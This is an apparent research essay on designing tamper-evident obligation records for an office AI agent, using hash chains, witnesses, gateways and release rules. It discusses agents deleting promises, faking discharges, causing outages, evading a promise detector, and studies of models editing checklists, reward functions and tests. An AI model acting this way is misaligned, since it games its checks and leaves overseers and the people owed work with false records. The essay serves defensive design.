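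To catch a rebuilt chain or a missing ending, someone outside the store must know what the record used to look like. The number of entries and the last hash are enough. If the finance department's server has a note reading "3 entries, 6be8", the note won't match a file with the coffee entry cut off, which has two entries and ends in 92c7, or the recomputed chain, which ends in 17b5. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. Its current hash appeared in the *New York Times*, so anyone who wanted to alter it would have had to alter every copy of the newspaper.

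The outside party, or witness, must check each new hash before storing it. If the finance server just overwrites the old hash, the agent can rewrite the list and send the new hash, and the server will store it. The server should require a consistency proof, which shows that the new list only adds entries to the old one. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log isn't tamper-evident if nobody audits it, and their own design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor.

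A dishonest logger might also keep two versions of the record. It could give Friday's script a list without the coffee contract and the office manager a list with it. Each list would be internally valid, so the script and the manager could detect the difference only by comparing roots. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, deals with these "split views" by having several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

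*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic agent events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. A "fork" here means two versions of the record that share a beginning and then diverge.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and published roots |
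|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event. In this design, each event contains the hash of the one before it, so no later event covers the last one. The Merkle layer closed that gap by sealing events in batches of 100, after which a changed event no longer matched its sealed hash. Each batch t also has a root that includes the previous batch's root,

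Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the top of that batch's tree, so the removal of a whole batch leaves a visible gap. Only the comparison with published roots revealed a fork. There were no false alarms.

The 100% figures hold only while the sealed hashes survive, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that once an intruder takes over, detecting that the end of the log has been cut off requires copies on another machine. The figures also come from a test log that divided evenly into batches of 100, so even its final event was in a sealed batch. An obligation file that gains ten entries a week would take ten weeks to fill a batch, and until then only the chain would protect its newest entries. Sealing and publishing after every entry seems better for such a file.

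The researchers published their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But they think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a public blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone neutral. The purchasing agent's colleagues can agree to use the finance server, but an outside supplier might not accept it.

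### Signed copies for the creditors

A witness that holds only a hash can prove that the coffee entry has gone, but the office manager needs a copy to show what it contained. Whenever the agent makes a promise, a component outside its control could sign the entry and send it to the creditor, in this case the office manager, together with its number in the list and the latest hash. If the entry later disappears or its deadline changes, she has the original wording, and the signature proves that she didn't make it up.

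Haber and Stornetta's first design worked along these lines. Their time-stamping service gave each client a signed certificate,

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

containing the sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the hash of the document, and linking information from the previous certificate. The service then told the client who came next. Anyone who doubted a certificate could call that next person and check that their certificate referred back to it. Secretly removing the coffee entry from such a sequence would leave a neighbour holding a certificate that contradicts the new version.

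The remaining attack is to invent a chain of false certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. That might work on a large network of strangers, but in an office with five creditors, a challenger could ask all of them. People also lose certificates, so Haber and Stornetta describe a version that links each certificate to the next k, and any one of those k clients can confirm it. In an office, the creditor's email system could store the copies and compare them with the record automatically, since few people will read a receipt for every small promise.

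Creditors can also prevent some forgeries if an obligation or a release counts only once the creditor has signed it. The agent then can't invent a promise to the front desk or a release from the office manager. A signed promise doesn't show whether anyone kept it, so detecting a false discharge takes other evidence. Storage design also can't help with promises that nobody wrote down. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a test where a hash chain over a harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the harness caught all of them.

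The table compares the designs, with each taken on its own.

| Design | Editing | Deletion | Hiding | Forging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the agent can edit | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Append-only permission | Blocks changes to old lines, but not false amendments | Blocks it unless the agent gains administrator rights | Stops the agent moving the file, but not flooding it | No protection |
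| Hash chain in the agent's store | Exposes it unless the agent recomputes the later hashes | The same, but a cut-off ending leaves no trace | No protection | No protection |
| Merkle tree in the agent's store | Exposes it unless the agent rebuilds the tree | Exposes it unless the agent rebuilds the tree | No protection | No protection |
| Latest hash and count with a witness | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it if the harness compares the loaded list with the count | Prevents only backdating |
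| Signed copies with creditors | Exposes it and preserves the original terms | Exposes it and preserves the entry | The creditor can produce the entry | Blocks invented promises and releases if creditors must sign them, but not false discharges |

A designer can combine these options. For the purchasing agent, an append-only file, a witness and creditor copies would take few resources and cover most of the cases in the table. The witness and the creditors can confirm only the entries that have reached them, so the agent's best opportunity to tamper is between making a promise and sending it out.

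### Will any of this hold against a more capable agent?

Isolating or encrypting the reward process is one way to prevent tampering, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect it to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Vulnerabilities in recent agent software give some support to this view. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, within months of its release in November 2025.

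Everitt and colleagues would rather remove the agent's reason to tamper. A designer can't rely on that alone, because an agent could also gain by altering the file that holds the snapshot used for scoring, so the designer still has to prevent the agent from changing that file.

The best reply to their doubt is that when independent parties hold copies, the agent has to alter every copy. Suppose three parties each keep one, somebody regularly compares them, and the agent has a 10% chance of altering any one of them unnoticed. The chance of altering all three unnoticed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Haber and Stornetta use the same arithmetic in a second design, where k clients must sign each time-stamp. A pseudorandom generator uses the document's hash to pick the signers, so a forger can't choose ones who would cooperate. If a fraction ε of clients would cooperate, the forger has to try about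 ε⁻ᵏ documents before all the chosen signers are dishonest. With ε at 10% and three signers, that is 1,000 documents. Haber and Stornetta argue that the method could work even with ε at 90%, though it would take about 130 signers to raise the expected number of attempts to a million.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the holders fail independently. If one administrator's password opens all three stores and the agent has a 10% chance of obtaining it, the agent has at least a 10% chance of altering every copy, and the second and third copies add almost no protection. Three servers with the same unpatched bug, or three checking agents that run on the same model, can also fail together.

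Uncertainty about the agent's ability also makes the failures correlated. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent can't alter any store and a 20% chance that it can alter each one independently with a probability of 50%. The overall probability for each store is still 10%, but the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the figure for independent failures. Tests on an agent too weak to alter any store would not reveal this risk.

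Extra holders can still be useful for some time. Under the penalty of 7, an honest agent spends 6 units of effort on the coffee contract, while deleting the entry takes 0.5 and so saves 5.5. If the only consequence of a discovered deletion is a fine of 10, deleting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 5.5/10, or 55%. With one holder, detection falls below that level when the agent can alter the copy unnoticed more than 45% of the time. With three independent holders, the agent would need a success rate of about 77% against each, and with five, about 85%. These figures ignore the extra effort of attacking several stores, which would make deletion less worthwhile still. Everitt and colleagues seem right that isolation won't hold indefinitely, but a designer can delay its failure considerably by adding holders that have little in common.

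### Separating the people and programs involved

Accountants have long had to keep holders independent, and they usually do so through separation of duties, which means that nobody should be able to both propose and approve a sensitive operation. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) applies this principle to agents by giving planning, approval, execution and auditing to different components, and by keeping the ledger of their actions where the agent cannot write to it. Jing also cites two controls from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST: AC-5, which requires separation of duties, and AU-9, which protects audit information from unauthorised modification and deletion.

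Agents can get around the separation between requesting and approving a change in a way that people usually can't. Jing cites an industry analysis observing that a human can't approve their own request, but agents can by routing it through one another. If the purchasing agent can ask a "records agent" to approve its changes, and both act on the same instructions or earn the same reward, the approval isn't an independent check.

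It would be sensible for the purchasing agent to propose entries, a small program to write them, and the creditors to confirm the ones that concern them. The finance server would hold the latest hash, and an auditor would compare the copies. No account, including any of the operator's, should have write access to more than one of these stores, since a company may also want to erase some of its promises. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log in the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator.

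Only one program should write entries, though many parties may propose them. When Jing let several processes write to the same ledger at once, 9.66% of records silently disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight. An auditor could easily mistake such losses for tampering. Zhang's log and Agent Flight Recorder avoid the problem by passing every entry through a single writer.

### Delay and outages

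Every additional holder of the record is another machine that can be slow or unreachable. Hashing takes very little time, since the full Agent Flight Recorder adds a median of about 48 microseconds per event. The more important delay is the time before a copy leaves the agent's reach. If the log records one event per second and publishes a root every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of entries are exposed to tampering. Publishing every ten events reduces this to ten seconds but raises the estimated cost on the cheaper network to $22.95 per 100,000 events.

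Schneier and Kelsey describe this as a setting that designers can adjust according to how often they expect intrusions. They also say that if a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, the logger can send every entry there as it is written. An office agent's obligation record is close to that case, because the record is tiny and the agent is online whenever it works. Sending each promise straight to a server that the agent can't log into would probably protect the record better than an elaborate scheme with hourly batches.

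The designer still has to decide what happens when a holder doesn't answer. Suppose each of three holders is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the agent needs all three signatures before it can make a promise, it will wait about 14% of the time. If any two are enough, it will wait less than 1% of the time. Haber and Stornetta suggest a similar relaxation for clients who can't be reached. But on the earlier figures, the chance of altering every copy of an entry unnoticed is 1% with two holders, ten times as high as with three.

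Letting the agent continue during an outage also gives it a reason to cause one. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention that an operator could deliberately delay publishing roots, and suggest that an outsider watch for irregular timing. The same watcher could flag any week when the finance server was unreachable just as an expensive promise was due. It seems reasonable to let the agent proceed with a small errand and collect the missing signature later, but the office manager can wait an hour for the coffee contract.

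### When someone has a right to be forgotten

A record that nobody can erase conflicts with laws that give people a right to have their personal data erased, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Obligation records contain personal data because every entry names a creditor and describes something that person wants. Other laws require operators to keep records. Zhang notes that the EU's AI Act requires them to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

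Agent Flight Recorder keeps the content of each event apart from the permanent log, which contains only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool. It can encrypt the content so that the operator can later erase it by destroying the key. Destroying one event's key isn't enough, because the software can derive it again from the key for the whole batch. The operator also has to destroy or replace the batch key, which is harder if one creditor asks for erasure and the others in the batch don't. A separate random key for each creditor would be simpler. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid claiming that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details still identify a person.

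Even a hash can reveal a short entry. Anyone who suspects that the record contains "book a medical appointment for Anna" can hash that sentence and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents people from confirming such guesses, as long as the operator keeps the number secret and destroys it with the content. The creditors' copies and any backups also need to be erased, which is a good reason to give witnesses only hashes and counts.

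Another approach, from Crosby and Wallach, is for the parties to agree in advance which old events the logger may delete. The logger can then prove that it deleted nothing else. An office might agree to delete the entry for each obligation a year after it is discharged, which would keep personal data from accumulating and leave open obligations in the record.

An agent could use any procedure for erasing personal data to delete an obligation. If it can't remove the coffee contract from the record, it might file a request to erase the office manager's data. Only the person concerned, or a privacy officer acting for them, should be able to start an erasure, and the agent should have no access to the keys. If the office manager asks for her name to be removed while the agent still owes her a contract, the record can keep the action and the deadline under a random identifier that only she and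 the privacy officer can link to her.

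## Getting every promise into the record and closing it only when it is met

A tamper-proof store protects only the entries that reach it. Every hash and signature in the store will be valid even if nobody enters the agent's promise to negotiate a coffee contract. The hashes will also be valid if the agent closes the centrifuge entry without sending any quotes. The designer needs something outside the agent to put promises into the record, and rules about what evidence is enough to close them.

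### Why a valid seal doesn't make a record complete

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgments from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor also found no framework that passed.

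*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports a test in which researchers gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

Harnesses also omit things from their records without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Everything in the saved record is true, and a reader has no sign that anything is missing. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

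Careful reading doesn't help much in finding omissions. The researchers asked two models whether aider's records were faithful accounts of what had happened. The first model rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. The second rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither could tell the two kinds apart. They did better on the invented sentence, which the first model caught in all 14 records and the second in 11 of 14. A judge who sees only the purchasing agent's file will probably also find it harder to notice a missing promise than a false one.

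*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that this problem cannot be solved using the file alone. Suppose the purchasing agent has signed a list of five promises. In one history, it made exactly those five. In another, it also promised to find a technician a cheaper supplier of gloves but never recorded that promise. The signed list is the same in both histories, so any rule that uses only the list must give the same verdict in both. "Complete" would be wrong in the second history and "incomplete" would be wrong in the first, so only "undecidable" is never wrong. Outside copies of the latest hash don't change this, because they cover only the entries the agent submitted.

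An auditor can show that a list of promises is incomplete with one authenticated message containing a promise that isn't on it. Showing that the list is complete is harder, because the auditor needs independent records that would reveal any missing promise.

### Comparing the record with an account the agent didn't write

Dai and colleagues built such an independent record for coding agents. Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so they logged what passed at both points in a ledger that the harness couldn't write to. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own record to find entries that had been omitted, which appeared only in the ledger, and entries that had been invented or rewritten, which appeared only in the harness's record.

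The final test used 84 runs with a model from a third vendor, and all the comparison rules were set before it began. The method caught 64 of 66 planted alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. On the 84 records with no planted alterations, the check for additions flagged none and the check for omissions flagged 15. Those 15 flags were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from each of those records.

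On an earlier set of records in five formats, the method caught 109 of 115 alterations. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the checks flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, and only one after they extended the list. All of these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to an office, but the results are good evidence that a simple comparison with a second account can find omissions that readers miss.

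An outside log can also contain falsehoods. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the false result. The log of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had the test program's exit code. Similarly, a log of everything the purchasing agent writes would include "I've sent the quotes" even if it hadn't sent them, and the mail server's log would be needed to check.

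### Recording the promise before the creditor receives it

An auditor who compares logs at the end of the month can find a missing promise, but the agent in next Monday's episode needs to know about it sooner. The designer can route every message through a gateway, a program outside the agent's control that works in this order:

1. The agent submits a draft message.
2. The gateway looks for a promise and checks whether the agent has the means to keep it.
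3. The gateway writes an entry with the creditor, condition, action, deadline and original wording.
4. Only then does the gateway send the message.
5. The creditor receives a receipt with the entry's number and terms.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for payments. A trusted service writes a payment into a journal before granting any authority to carry it out. In the paper's example, an agent requests a $200 hotel payment and no reply arrives before the timeout. Pausing the agent doesn't recall the payment, which may already have gone through or may complete minutes later.

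Let J be the set of payments in the journal, R those that can still happen, and E those that have happened. The rule guarantees that at every moment

R ∪ E ⊆ J

so the journal contains every payment that has happened or still could. The proof checks each possible step. All three sets start empty. A payment can enter R only if it's already in J, carrying it out moves it from R to E, and cancelling it just removes it from R.

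For the purchasing agent, R would contain the promises in messages waiting to go out, and E would contain the promises that have reached creditors. If the gateway crashes halfway through, the record may list a promise that the creditor never received, but it will include every promise she did receive. An extra entry is easier to correct than a missing one, since someone can look up whether the message went out.

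Nandi and colleagues also use a "fence", which stops new entries to the list of payments so that the business can close its books. A payment that the service has already authorised may still go through after that. An office gateway could use a fence on Friday evening to stop the list of promises from growing, but the harness would still have to find out what happened to any messages left in the outbox.

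The researchers checked their proofs by computer, and the proofs failed when they removed any one of eight premises, including the rule that recording comes first. But they tested the software only with a simulated payment provider, and the guarantee depends on every payment passing through the service. A payment sent by another route leaves no trace in the journal. The purchasing agent might have similar routes around the gateway, such as a second email account, comments in a shared document, or another agent that passes on messages. The designer has to close these routes or put a gateway on each.

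### Finding promises in ordinary messages

The order of recording doesn't help if the gateway fails to recognise a promise. Tang and colleagues built a detector that reads the request, the reply and any tool calls, then extracts each promise about the future. According to human labels, 94% of the replies it flagged contained a promise, but it missed 31% of the replies that contained one. A gateway with the same miss rate would leave the promises in those replies unrecorded.

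Training could make this worse. If the agent is not penalized for breaking an unrecorded promise, it may learn to phrase promises in ways that the detector misses, as the REALab agent learned to move the blocks without triggering the tampering detector.

Creditors can catch some of the promises missing from the record if the receipt appears in the message itself, for example as "Recorded as no. 43: three centrifuge quotes." They would notice a missing line more easily than an email that never arrives. If they reported half of the missing receipts, about 85% of the messages would be covered instead of 69%. One half is a guess, and busy people might notice far fewer. A weekly list of what the agent owes each person would give them a second chance to spot missing promises and let them correct entries with the wrong terms.

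It seems fairer to let a creditor report a missing promise at any time, and to add it if the gateway's copy of the message supports her claim, than to count only promises that have a receipt. Counting only those would make the record complete by definition, but the agent could still please people with promises it never had to keep.

### Vague promises and promises the agent can't keep

"I'll look into it" is hard to record because it doesn't specify what the agent will do or when. Tang and colleagues count "I'll get back to you" as a promise with an unspecified time, but exclude offers ("want me to draft it?"), statements of ability and polite closings such as "feel free to ask anytime". An office gateway could use the same distinctions, return any draft that contains a vague promise, and ask the agent to specify an action and a date.

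If a vague promise reaches the creditor anyway, the record needs default terms, such as a useful answer within five working days. Otherwise the agent could avoid every penalty by making only vague promises, because nobody could tell when it had broken one.

The entry should also say what will count as completion. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a company's proposal for settling deals made by agents, would have the parties agree on acceptance criteria and the required evidence before work begins. Agreement is much easier then, because no one has a stake in the answer yet. The design also uses signatures, which would be excessive for most office promises, but the gateway could still write "three quotes from different suppliers, for the specified model, in the lab manager's mailbox", and the lab manager could object when she gets the receipt.

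An agent may make promises it has no way to keep. It may have no tool for the action, it may not be running at the promised time, or it may say "a colleague will call you back" when it can't commit the colleague to anything. Tang and colleagues gave four open-weight models requests for later help but no tools and no information about when they would run. The models made a promise they couldn't keep, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it also judged the responses.

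Telling the open-weight models what they could and couldn't do reduced the rate to 25.0%, but it had no effect when they had a scheduling tool. Asking the model to rewrite each flagged reply worked better. It cut failures by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 points with the scheduler, where wrongful refusals rose by only 0.8 points. A gateway that holds a draft and asks for another would do much the same. But rewriting removes the promise instead of making the missing tool call, so when the agent can keep its word, the gateway should record the promise and set the reminder itself.

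If the creditor has already received a promise that is impossible to keep, the record should still list it, because she may be relying on it and someone has to tell her it won't be kept. The agent also shouldn't be able to close an entry by declaring the promise impossible, or it could easily get out of the coffee contract.

### Who may release or change an obligation

Wei and colleagues use the word "standing" for the power to release an agent from a promise. For a commitment c owed to creditor y, the people with standing are

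St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : the operator's policy lets z release c}

Whether someone can cancel a promise depends on the particular promise, not on their rank. The lab manager's boss can't cancel her quotes unless the operator's policy allows it, but a junior technician can if she has asked him to decide.

The other ways to close or change an entry need similar rules. The table sets out a reasonable scheme for the purchasing agent.

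| Change | Who may make it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | Nobody can do it by declaration, because the agent has to do the work | A record from a system the agent doesn't control, or the creditor's confirmation |
| Release | The creditor, her delegate, or someone the policy authorises | A message from that person's own account that identifies the obligation |
| New terms or a later deadline | The same people, with the operator's agreement if the new terms ask more of the agent | The old and new terms, and a message accepting the change |
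| Expiry | Nobody, because the condition has to fail | Confirmation from the relevant source, such as the supplier |
| Reinstatement after a release | The creditor or her delegate | A new request, which the gateway records as a new entry |

A deadline needs the same protection as a release, because an agent that could postpone the coffee contract every week would never have to negotiate it. The agent can ask for more time, but the old deadline should stand until the creditor agrees.

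The evidence also has to show what the person agreed to. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a document agent's chat interface logs a confirmation under a user's account, and the agent emails a file to an outside address. The logged confirmation doesn't satisfy the firm's policy, which requires an approval that names the recipient and the file, and the authorization server has none. Similarly, an office manager who clicks "yes" when the agent offers to clear old items hasn't released it from the coffee contract.

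### How well models apply these rules

Wei and colleagues tested models in a simulated office chat. Someone asks the agent to do a task once a condition is met, the agent promises to do it, and a later message may cancel the request. They combined 15 situations, two policies, two delays, eight types of task and three wordings into 1,440 episodes. They used 360 for development and reported results on the other 1,080.

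An agent can wrongly drop a promise because someone without standing told it to, or wrongly carry one out after the creditor has released it from the promise. The second error does harm too, for instance if the agent orders equipment that nobody wants any more. Without a stated policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then did the task a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B never made that error, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it not to bother.

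The models also handled reinstatements badly. In runs without a policy, when the creditor cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead at least 67% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 8% of the time.

A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a request made the larger models much less likely to drop promises wrongly, but it didn't stop the smaller ones from carrying out cancelled tasks. When given a correct list of open promises and creditors, Gemma-4-12B carried out released promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, because the list still showed them as open after their release. When the list included each promise's current status, the rate fell to 32%. An obligation record should therefore show whether each promise is still owed and who last changed its status.

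The ledgers the models kept themselves provided this information and nearly eliminated the second error in four of the five models tested, but without a policy they also contained the false releases described earlier. The table shows the results of combining a ledger with the policy. Strict accuracy is the share of runs in which the model did the right thing and, when required, told the creditor why it had dropped the promise.

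| Model | False releases in ledger, no policy | False releases in ledger, with policy | Strict accuracy, policy alone | Strict accuracy, policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 46% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77% | 1% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84% | 14% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 68% | 35% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 42% | 0% | 49% | 83% |

The gain in accuracy is clear only for gpt-6-luna, since the confidence intervals overlap for the other four models. For gpt-6-luna, the policy and the ledger complemented each other. With the policy alone, the model carried out 49% of the promises it had been released from, up from 21%, perhaps because the policy made it more reluctant to drop a promise. The ledger let it keep track of which promises the creditor had actually cancelled.

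### Should the agent close its own entries?

These results are a good reason to let an agent keep a ledger. The agent is often the first to learn that something has changed, and it works better when it can write that down. If it could also close entries itself, creditors wouldn't have to confirm every small errand.

But the case against letting the agent make the final decision is stronger. Llama-3.1-8B recorded false releases in 68% of runs even when it was given the policy, and it had nothing to gain from them. gpt-6-luna had a perfect score, but that doesn't show what it would do if a false release saved it six units of effort. False discharges can benefit an agent just as much.

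Models also overstate what they have finished. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, ran agents based on seven models on 87 tasks that involved using tools and producing files. The agents claimed to have completed the task 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official tests confirmed it. The gap doesn't show that any of the agents were dishonest, and office promises may be easier to judge than these tasks. But a scorer that accepted the agents' word would have counted many unfinished tasks as done.

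Li and colleagues propose that the agent should only request completion, and that a separate program should change the official status once a trusted checker supplies the evidence. The program can record success or failure, and a pass goes out of date if someone later changes the file it was based on. Requirements that are too vague or subjective to check remain as advice to the agent and can't block completion.

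The purchasing agent could use two lists in the same way. It could write whatever working notes it found useful in its own ledger, including "technician says the quotes aren't needed", but the official record would change only through the gateway. Many small promises would need no human attention. For example, the mail server can confirm that the front desk received a delivery date. When the next episode starts, the harness should show the agent the official status of each promise beside its notes, so that an old mistake in the notes doesn't lead it to drop an open obligation.

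### What counts as evidence that the agent kept its promise

A record can be accurate and still not show whether the agent kept its promise. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that must cancel an order after someone revokes its approval. A logged cancellation request doesn't show that the supplier cancelled the order, or that the cancellation was still in force at the deadline. If the log contains no request, the agent may still have cancelled the order through an unlogged channel.

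They therefore use three verdicts: no violation, violation and undetermined. A valid response by the deadline is enough for a verdict of no violation, even if other parts of the log are missing. A verdict of violation requires logs that cover every relevant channel up to the deadline and contain no valid response. If the logs have gaps and don't show a valid response by the deadline, the verdict is undetermined.

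To find out which details matter, the researchers collected 398 pairs of runs in which one run met its duty and the other violated it. They then removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether the recipient got the message, who was authorised to act, or whether a repair was still working at the deadline. The two runs then looked identical in 82.4% of the pairs. Restoring the evidence made 97.9% of those pairs distinguishable. The researchers chose the pairs to test these details, so the figures don't show how often ordinary logs fall short. But they do show that even a perfect judge can't make up for the details missing from an entry such as "quotes sent".

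For an obligation record, the evidence should show that the result reached the creditor, matches the recorded terms and still stood at the deadline. For instance, the chair refund shouldn't count as discharged if the supplier reversed it the next day. A payment isn't enough either, because a valid payment can go through for a service that was defective or never arrived, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out.

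Each piece of evidence should also close only one entry. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could use last month's email of quotes to close this month's request. Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to add false lines to records without detection. The model never succeeded with new text, but all 35 of its attempts to reuse a genuine sentence got past the original check, which tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. They then changed one line of code so that each sentence could count only once, and the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The new check also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

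### One obligation from promise to discharge

In the example of the lab manager's quotes, the agent drafts its message on Monday of week one: "Once you've finalized the specification, I'll get three quotes for the centrifuge." The gateway returns the draft because the promise has no deadline, and the agent adds "within five working days". The gateway then creates entry 43 and sends the message with a receipt. The obligation remains conditional until the specification is finalized.

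On Wednesday of week two, the lab manager marks the specification as final. The document system reports this to the gateway, and entry 43 becomes due the following Wednesday. On Friday, a technician tells the agent not to bother getting the quotes because the lab is buying a used centrifuge. The agent proposes a release, but the technician has no authority to approve it, so the gateway asks the lab manager. She replies that she still wants the quotes.

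The agent sends them on Monday of week three and asks for the entry to be marked complete. The mail server confirms that the message reached her mailbox, and a program finds three attachments from three suppliers. The gateway marks the entry provisionally discharged and gives the lab manager five working days to object. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan use a similar appeal window before a settlement becomes final.

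If she never answers, whether the entry can close should depend on the other evidence. Here the mail server and the attachments support the agent, so the entry can close as "discharged, not confirmed by the creditor". If the only evidence were the agent's own statement, the entry should stay open and go to a person to check. If silence always counted as agreement, the agent could close any entry by asking for confirmation while the creditor was on holiday. But if it never did, a creditor who ignores her email could leave an honest agent with an open obligation forever, and the agent would have a reason to pester her. Silence should never count as a release or as consent to a later deadline, because those changes depend entirely on what the creditor wants.

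Now suppose she objects on Tuesday because the third quote is for a machine that holds 12 tubes and the specification says 24. The program counted the attachments but didn't check their contents. Someone who isn't responsible for the agent's results compares the quote with the specification, agrees with her and reopens the entry. The agent still has until Wednesday to get a third quote. If it sends one on Thursday, the record should show that the obligation was met late.

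She might instead object that nothing arrived, in which case the mail server's log can show whether the message reached her mailbox. If she says she wanted four quotes, the receipt shows the number agreed, and a fourth quote would be a change to the terms.

The mail server's log for that hour might also be missing, with no other copy of the message. The verdict is then undetermined, and the designer has to decide whether to penalize the agent. Never penalizing undetermined cases would give an agent that could delete logs a reason to do so, but if they always carried a penalty, the agent would be penalized for other people's outages. It seems reasonable to waive the penalty only when the agent had no way to cause the gap, and to ask the agent to send the quotes again in any case.

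Friday's script runs in week three, before the time for objections has ended, so it may count entry 43 as met and the lab manager may prove it wrong in week four. If training scores each episode separately, a penalty in week four won't discourage the false claim. The designer could delay the score and apply it to week three later, but the agent would then gain by talking the lab manager out of an objection. Better checks on the attachments before Friday would leave fewer entries whose scores depend on what she says afterwards.

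## Testing whether an agent tampers with its record

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether agents tamper with obligation records. Such a test would reward an agent for honouring recorded obligations and let it write to the record. Wei and colleagues came closest, since their agents kept their own ledgers, but no reward depended on the entries. Experiments on checklists, software tests and logs offer some evidence about whether the purchasing agent would delete the coffee contract, but a designer still has to test the agent itself.

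### Evidence from checklists, tests and logs

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with flattery. This training led to some more serious cheating, including models editing their own reward function. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, recreated the tasks with OpenAI models. In one task, the agent earns a high reward only if it edits a checklist to show that it finished important research work it hasn't done, which would be a false discharge in an obligation record.

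In 10,000 single-attempt trials, gpt-4o-mini never edited the checklist this way, and GPT-4o did so 0.2% of the time. The researchers then showed each model its low reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again in the same context. With several tries, gpt-4o-mini edited the checklist in 2% of runs, and the highest rate for any model was 97%. Neither GPT-4o nor gpt-4o-mini changed its reward function through reflection alone. After fine-tuning on high-scoring attempts that it had reached through reflection, gpt-4o-mini did so in two of three training runs, though very rarely.

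The 97% isn't a rate of deliberate deception, because the task offered no honest way to earn a high reward and some models only tried to finish the work after the prompt told them it was too late. The effect of reflection is still relevant to obligation records, because a purchasing agent that sees its score every Friday and keeps notes can learn from one week to the next. A test that gives it a single attempt could miss tampering that would appear after a month.

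*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating on programming tasks by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function rejects 7. The prompt told agents to stop and point out such contradictions, so any agent that passed had cheated. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test had a wrong expected result, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

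The researchers also tried several ways to reduce cheating.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to near zero | Agents did worse |
| Make the tests read-only | Stopped edits, but not other shortcuts | Agents did better than with hidden tests |
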